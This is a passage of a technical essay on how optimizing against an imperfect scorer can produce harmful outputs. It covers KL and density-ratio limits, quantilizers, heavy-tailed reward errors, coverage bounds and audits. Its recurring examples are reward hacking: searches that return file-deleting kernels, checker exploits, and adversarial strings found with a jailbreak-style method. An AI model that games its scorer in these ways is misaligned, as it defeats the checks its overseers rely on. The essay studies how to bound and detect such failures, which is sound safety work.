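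By the data processing inequality, a search that diverges from the base model by K nats returns an outcome of base probability p with probability at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p). Because p appears only inside a logarithm, the highest possible probability falls slowly as p decreases. At 3.6 nats, lowering p from one in a million to one in a trillion only about halves the highest possible probability, as the exact values in the table show.

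| Base probability | Highest probability under best-of-100 | Highest probability at 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 | 62% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 31% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 20% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 15% |

An ordinary scoring error can produce the dangerous distribution. Suppose the scorer gives file-deleting kernels one point more than all other kernels, which get equal scores. The tilted distribution with λ = 1/13 multiplies the odds of a file-deleting kernel by e¹³, or about 440,000, so these kernels make up 31% of its outputs. Since the tilted distribution has the highest average score for its divergence, a designer who maximizes the average score under a 3.6-nat limit gets this distribution.

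A blockwise search can also come close. Suppose a file-deleting kernel consists of 16 blocks, and the base model writes each one with probability 0.42 if the earlier ones are in place, so it writes the whole kernel about once in a million attempts. If the scorer ranks these blocks highest, a search that picks the best of four candidates at each step selects the harmful block 89% of the time and completes the kernel in 15% of runs. If the scorer also rates all candidates equally after the first step with no harmful candidate, the total drift is 3.6 nats. Best-of-4 on whole kernels writes the same number of tokens but would return the harmful kernel at most four times in a million.

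### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using a limit of this kind to make AI systems safer. Her 2016 paper describes a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The system would then be a compromise between imitating people and maximizing the score.

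A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%, so it makes each action at most 100 times as likely. If c(y) is any cost that is never negative, then

Σ s(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(y) c(y)

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, and the designer doesn't have to know what the cost is. This guarantee requires a limit on the largest density ratio. If a search made one action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound. Among all distributions within the limit, the quantilizer has the highest average score, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring actions as far as the limit allows and drops the rest.

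A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, one nat more than the limit for best-of-100, although both can raise a rare outcome's probability at most 100-fold. Ranking the two by KL divergence would therefore make the quantilizer seem more dangerous, even though its worst-case guarantee is the same.

An engineer can approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 kernels and picking one at random from the top ten. The expected number of copies of a harmful kernel among the draws is 1,000 times its base probability, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the 100-fold limit still holds. Drawing 10,000 and picking from the top 100 keeps the same limit, whereas drawing more samples in ordinary best-of-n loosens it.

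How much harm the guarantee allows depends on how likely harmful outputs are under the base distribution. If one base kernel in a hundred deletes files, a 0.01-quantilizer might return only kernels that delete files. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This is because the limits multiply when a system makes several choices in a row. Two choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. Blockwise search has the same problem, which is how the harmful kernel above reached 15%.

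Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the score and a hidden part the score omits. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and averages at most k under the base distribution, a quantilizer's average performance is at least its average score minus k/q. For k = 0.02 points, the average hidden loss is at most 0.2 points at q = 0.1 and 2 points at q = 0.01. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore improves the guarantee only if it raises the average score by more than 1.8 points.

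The guarantee no longer holds if the hidden part can also be an unlimited benefit. Suppose half of all base actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and the other half have a hidden loss of 1,000. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks safe, but a 0.5-quantilizer could select exactly the harmful half. Carey proves that only unmodified imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee in this case.

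Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games and control tasks, training them to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. They had higher true performance than reinforcement learning on all three. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on a hopping robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including video pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. Because the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, the results are stronger evidence about the method than about the theorem.

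### Unlimited score at almost no divergence

A limit on KL divergence also does not always limit how much a search can gain from errors in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error and studies errors with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. It proves that if the base model's scores have a heavy tail, then for any average score and any KL limit, however small, some policy (a distribution over outputs) reaches that score within that limit. If the tail is light, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

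The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the chance of scoring above it to c/t. Each such output is worth more than t points, so the average score rises by about c or more. If F(t) is the base model's chance of scoring above t, the divergence is at most roughly

(c/t) ln(1/F(t))

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. The table shows this construction for a heavy tail and a light one.

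| Base chance of scoring above t | Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 |
| e^−t (light) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^−t (light) | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the second row, 99.9% of outputs are essentially ordinary samples. If true quality has a light tail, its average hardly changes, so almost the whole gain of 1,500 points is error. "Catastrophic" here means that the search achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. But the same proof works with harm in place of the score. If harm has a heavy tail under the base model, a policy can have enormous average harm at a tiny KL divergence. A limit on the density ratio prevents this. For example, best-of-100 keeps the ratio at or below 100, so it can raise the average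 of any non-negative quantity at most 100-fold.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that a search will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They therefore also study selection by a threshold, as in sampling until an output scores high enough. Suppose the error is independent of true quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the outputs that pass falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because nearly every very high score comes from a huge error that is unrelated to quality. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

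The good result requires the noise in the score to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The score has random noise with variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and no noise otherwise. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, yet almost all the highest-scoring outputs are mediocre. The paper says average quality approaches 0 as the score threshold rises, but the limit should be 1, because among the outputs with noisy scores, the better ones pass a high threshold more often. With either limit, further selection soon stops helping.

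### Do real scores have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, neither model's scores showed a clear heavy tail, although Starling's results were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked approximately normal, which implies a light tail.

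Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for token strings with high Starling scores, using a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary texts, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Best-of-60,000 has a smaller divergence and would almost certainly raise the score far more.

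These measurements can't rule out rare errors. A flaw that affects one text in a million has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16,000 samples. The search for high scores covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and stronger methods might find worse ones. A light-tailed score also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, because heavy tails in the error and in true quality could cancel out. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

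If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality would not have fallen as it did in Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because outputs that a reward model greatly overrates also have features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. If the first explanation is right, light-tailed errors are not enough to make a KL limit safe.

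Program checkers may be more prone to extreme errors than reward models. In the circle-packing experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, some exploits scored billions of times as high as the best genuine packing. A designer who knows the highest plausible score can cap it. Capping is harder when true quality has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses if its reward were capped.

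### Coverage and the error of the proxy

KL divergence and the largest density ratio are two ends of a range. In between is coverage, the density ratio averaged over the outputs of the distribution in question. If a search has coverage C, and the proxy's root-mean-square error on base samples is ε, Huang and colleagues use the inequality

average error on the search's outputs ≤ ε √C

For best-of-100, the coverage C is at most about 50, so the average error is at most about 7ε. The search that deletes files in 30% of runs has a coverage of 90,000, which allows an average error of up to 300ε. Coverage therefore distinguishes two searches with almost the same KL divergence.

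The logarithm of coverage is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is at most 3.9 nats for best-of-100 and 11.4 nats for the file-deleting search. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL keeps the average score finite for a class of heavy tails. In the paper's experiments, this limit also made the proxy agree better with a gold score. The theory covers tails that fall like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, so it does not cover power laws such as 1/t³, which have heavier tails.

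Huang and colleagues also derive how the best n depends on the proxy's error. They compare best-of-n with a better policy that has coverage C. Apart from constants, its shortfall in true quality is at most

R C ln(R/ε²)/n + ε √n

where R is the range of possible scores. The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain one that the proxy overrates. Apart from logarithmic factors, balancing them gives a best n proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so a proxy with one-eighth of the error supports four times as many samples. The bound describes the worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct tasks where the shortfall really does grow in proportion to ε√n.

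In best-of-n, n sets both how many samples the search examines and how strongly it selects. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method that accepts a base sample with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A parameter β sets the cutoff and limits the largest density ratio to about R/β, where R is the maximum score, regardless of how many samples the search draws. The ratio can grow much larger in a tilted distribution, because its weights grow exponentially with the score. For scores between 0 and 1, the largest density ratio is about 10 with β = 0.1, but it can approach e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in a tilted distribution with λ = 0.1.

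They tested the method on a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 samples per problem. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered the base model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method left it about the same. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the new method on the same problems. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers chose the best β for each case, so the results support the method mainly as protection against a weak reward model.

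All of these bounds depend on ε, which is easy to underestimate. If a scorer overrates one output in a million by two points and is otherwise perfect, ε is only 0.002, and a test on thousands of base samples would probably find no errors. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyze how many expert labels it takes to correct such a scorer. Their model has K different bad outputs with a combined base probability of one in a million, and each label corrects the score of one output. For K = 100 and enough optimization, labeling 70 million base samples still leaves many bad outputs uncorrected. But about 1,500 labels correct all of them with 95% probability if the labeled outputs come from what the paper calls the envelope distribution. This is the output distribution of a model optimized against the uncorrected scorer, with extra weight on the rarer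 outputs.

The calculation assumes that the corrected scorer and the true objective are close to the original scorer, which is hard to verify. But the method also worked in the paper's experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, where labels from base samples did not remove the exploits.

### Five measures, ten counterexamples

A measure of drift would be a useful warning if it were high when score and true quality no longer agree, and low when they do. Each of the five measures can give a false alarm or miss a real disagreement.

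| Measure | High without a specification failure | Low despite a failure |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | A search always returns the same correct kernel, for 122 nats | A search deletes files in 30% of runs, for 3.5 nats |
| Surprisal | A correct kernel uses random letters as variable names | A beam search for low perplexity returns wrong solutions that are more probable than the right ones |
| Effective sample count | A kernel has a genuine speedup that none of a million base samples reaches | The ReLU shortcut turns up among five base samples |
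| Gap between score and quality | A noisy score rises from 4 to 8 while quality rises from 3 to 6, so the gap doubles | The scorer and the trusted judge overrate the same outputs equally |
| Change of strategy | AlphaGo plays Move 37 | Deleting five characters makes a program keep every entry it should have discarded |

The last example assumes a strategy measure based on text or structure, since a behavioral measure could catch that exploit.

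Four of the measures compare outputs with the base model, so they can miss failures that the base model already produces. If half of all base samples exploit a test, a search that always exploits it adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats of KL divergence and has an effective sample count of two, and its wording and strategy may both be ordinary. Failures can also be close to ordinary behavior. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* describes a system that has to fill a cup as full as possible. Overfilling the cup is an extreme result, but the system might instead break it by moving it next to a wall to catch more water. This takes little optimization, because the system only has to change something that the designer assumed would stay fixed.

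Surprisal gives the weakest protection. A search that always returns one output has a density ratio of 1/p for that output, so a surprisal of 122 nats corresponds to a ratio of e¹²². The post *when to use quantilization* explains that penalizing improbability in the score doesn't solve this, because the optimizer still tends to settle on one fixed action, and all the hidden loss may lie in that action. A quantilizer avoids this because it has to spread its choices over a fraction of the base distribution.

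The gap is the only measure that refers to true quality, but its size includes both harmless noise and real exploits. The slope of quality against score separates them better, and it is positive in the noisy example. A negative slope means that stronger selection raises the score but lowers quality, so the search has gone too far for that scorer. Estimating the slope requires the same trusted judge as the gap, and errors that the judge shares with the scorer distort both.

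### Combining a density-ratio limit with an audit

The most useful combination is a limit on the largest density ratio and an audit of base samples. The audit easily finds failures that are common under the base model, which the limit can't prevent. The limit caps how much more likely search can make failures that are too rare for the audit to find.

If a judge examines N base samples and finds no failures, the base failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so the failure rate of best-of-n is below about 3n/N. To show that best-of-100 fails in fewer than one run in a thousand, an engineer would need 300,000 base samples with no failures. The ReLU shortcut would probably appear in the first few samples. A one-in-a-million failure would probably not appear in the 300,000 samples, but best-of-100 would return it in at most one run in ten thousand.

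Auditing the search's own outputs gives the same guarantee with far fewer judgments. It requires only 3,000 clean results from best-of-100, although producing them still takes 300,000 samples. But the guarantee from auditing base samples holds for any scorer, including one the engineer adopts later, as long as the task and base model stay the same. An audit of search outputs has to be repeated whenever the scorer changes, because a new scorer may favor different failures.

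Both audits depend on a judge who recognizes a failure on sight. Measuring surprisal or strategy could help the judge choose which outputs to inspect most closely, but a guarantee for all outputs still requires checking either a random sample or every one.

The n-fold limit does not hold for evolutionary search, so an audit of base samples gives no useful guarantee there. The engineer has to audit complete runs instead. At 20,000 model calls per run, 3,000 clean results would take 60 million calls.
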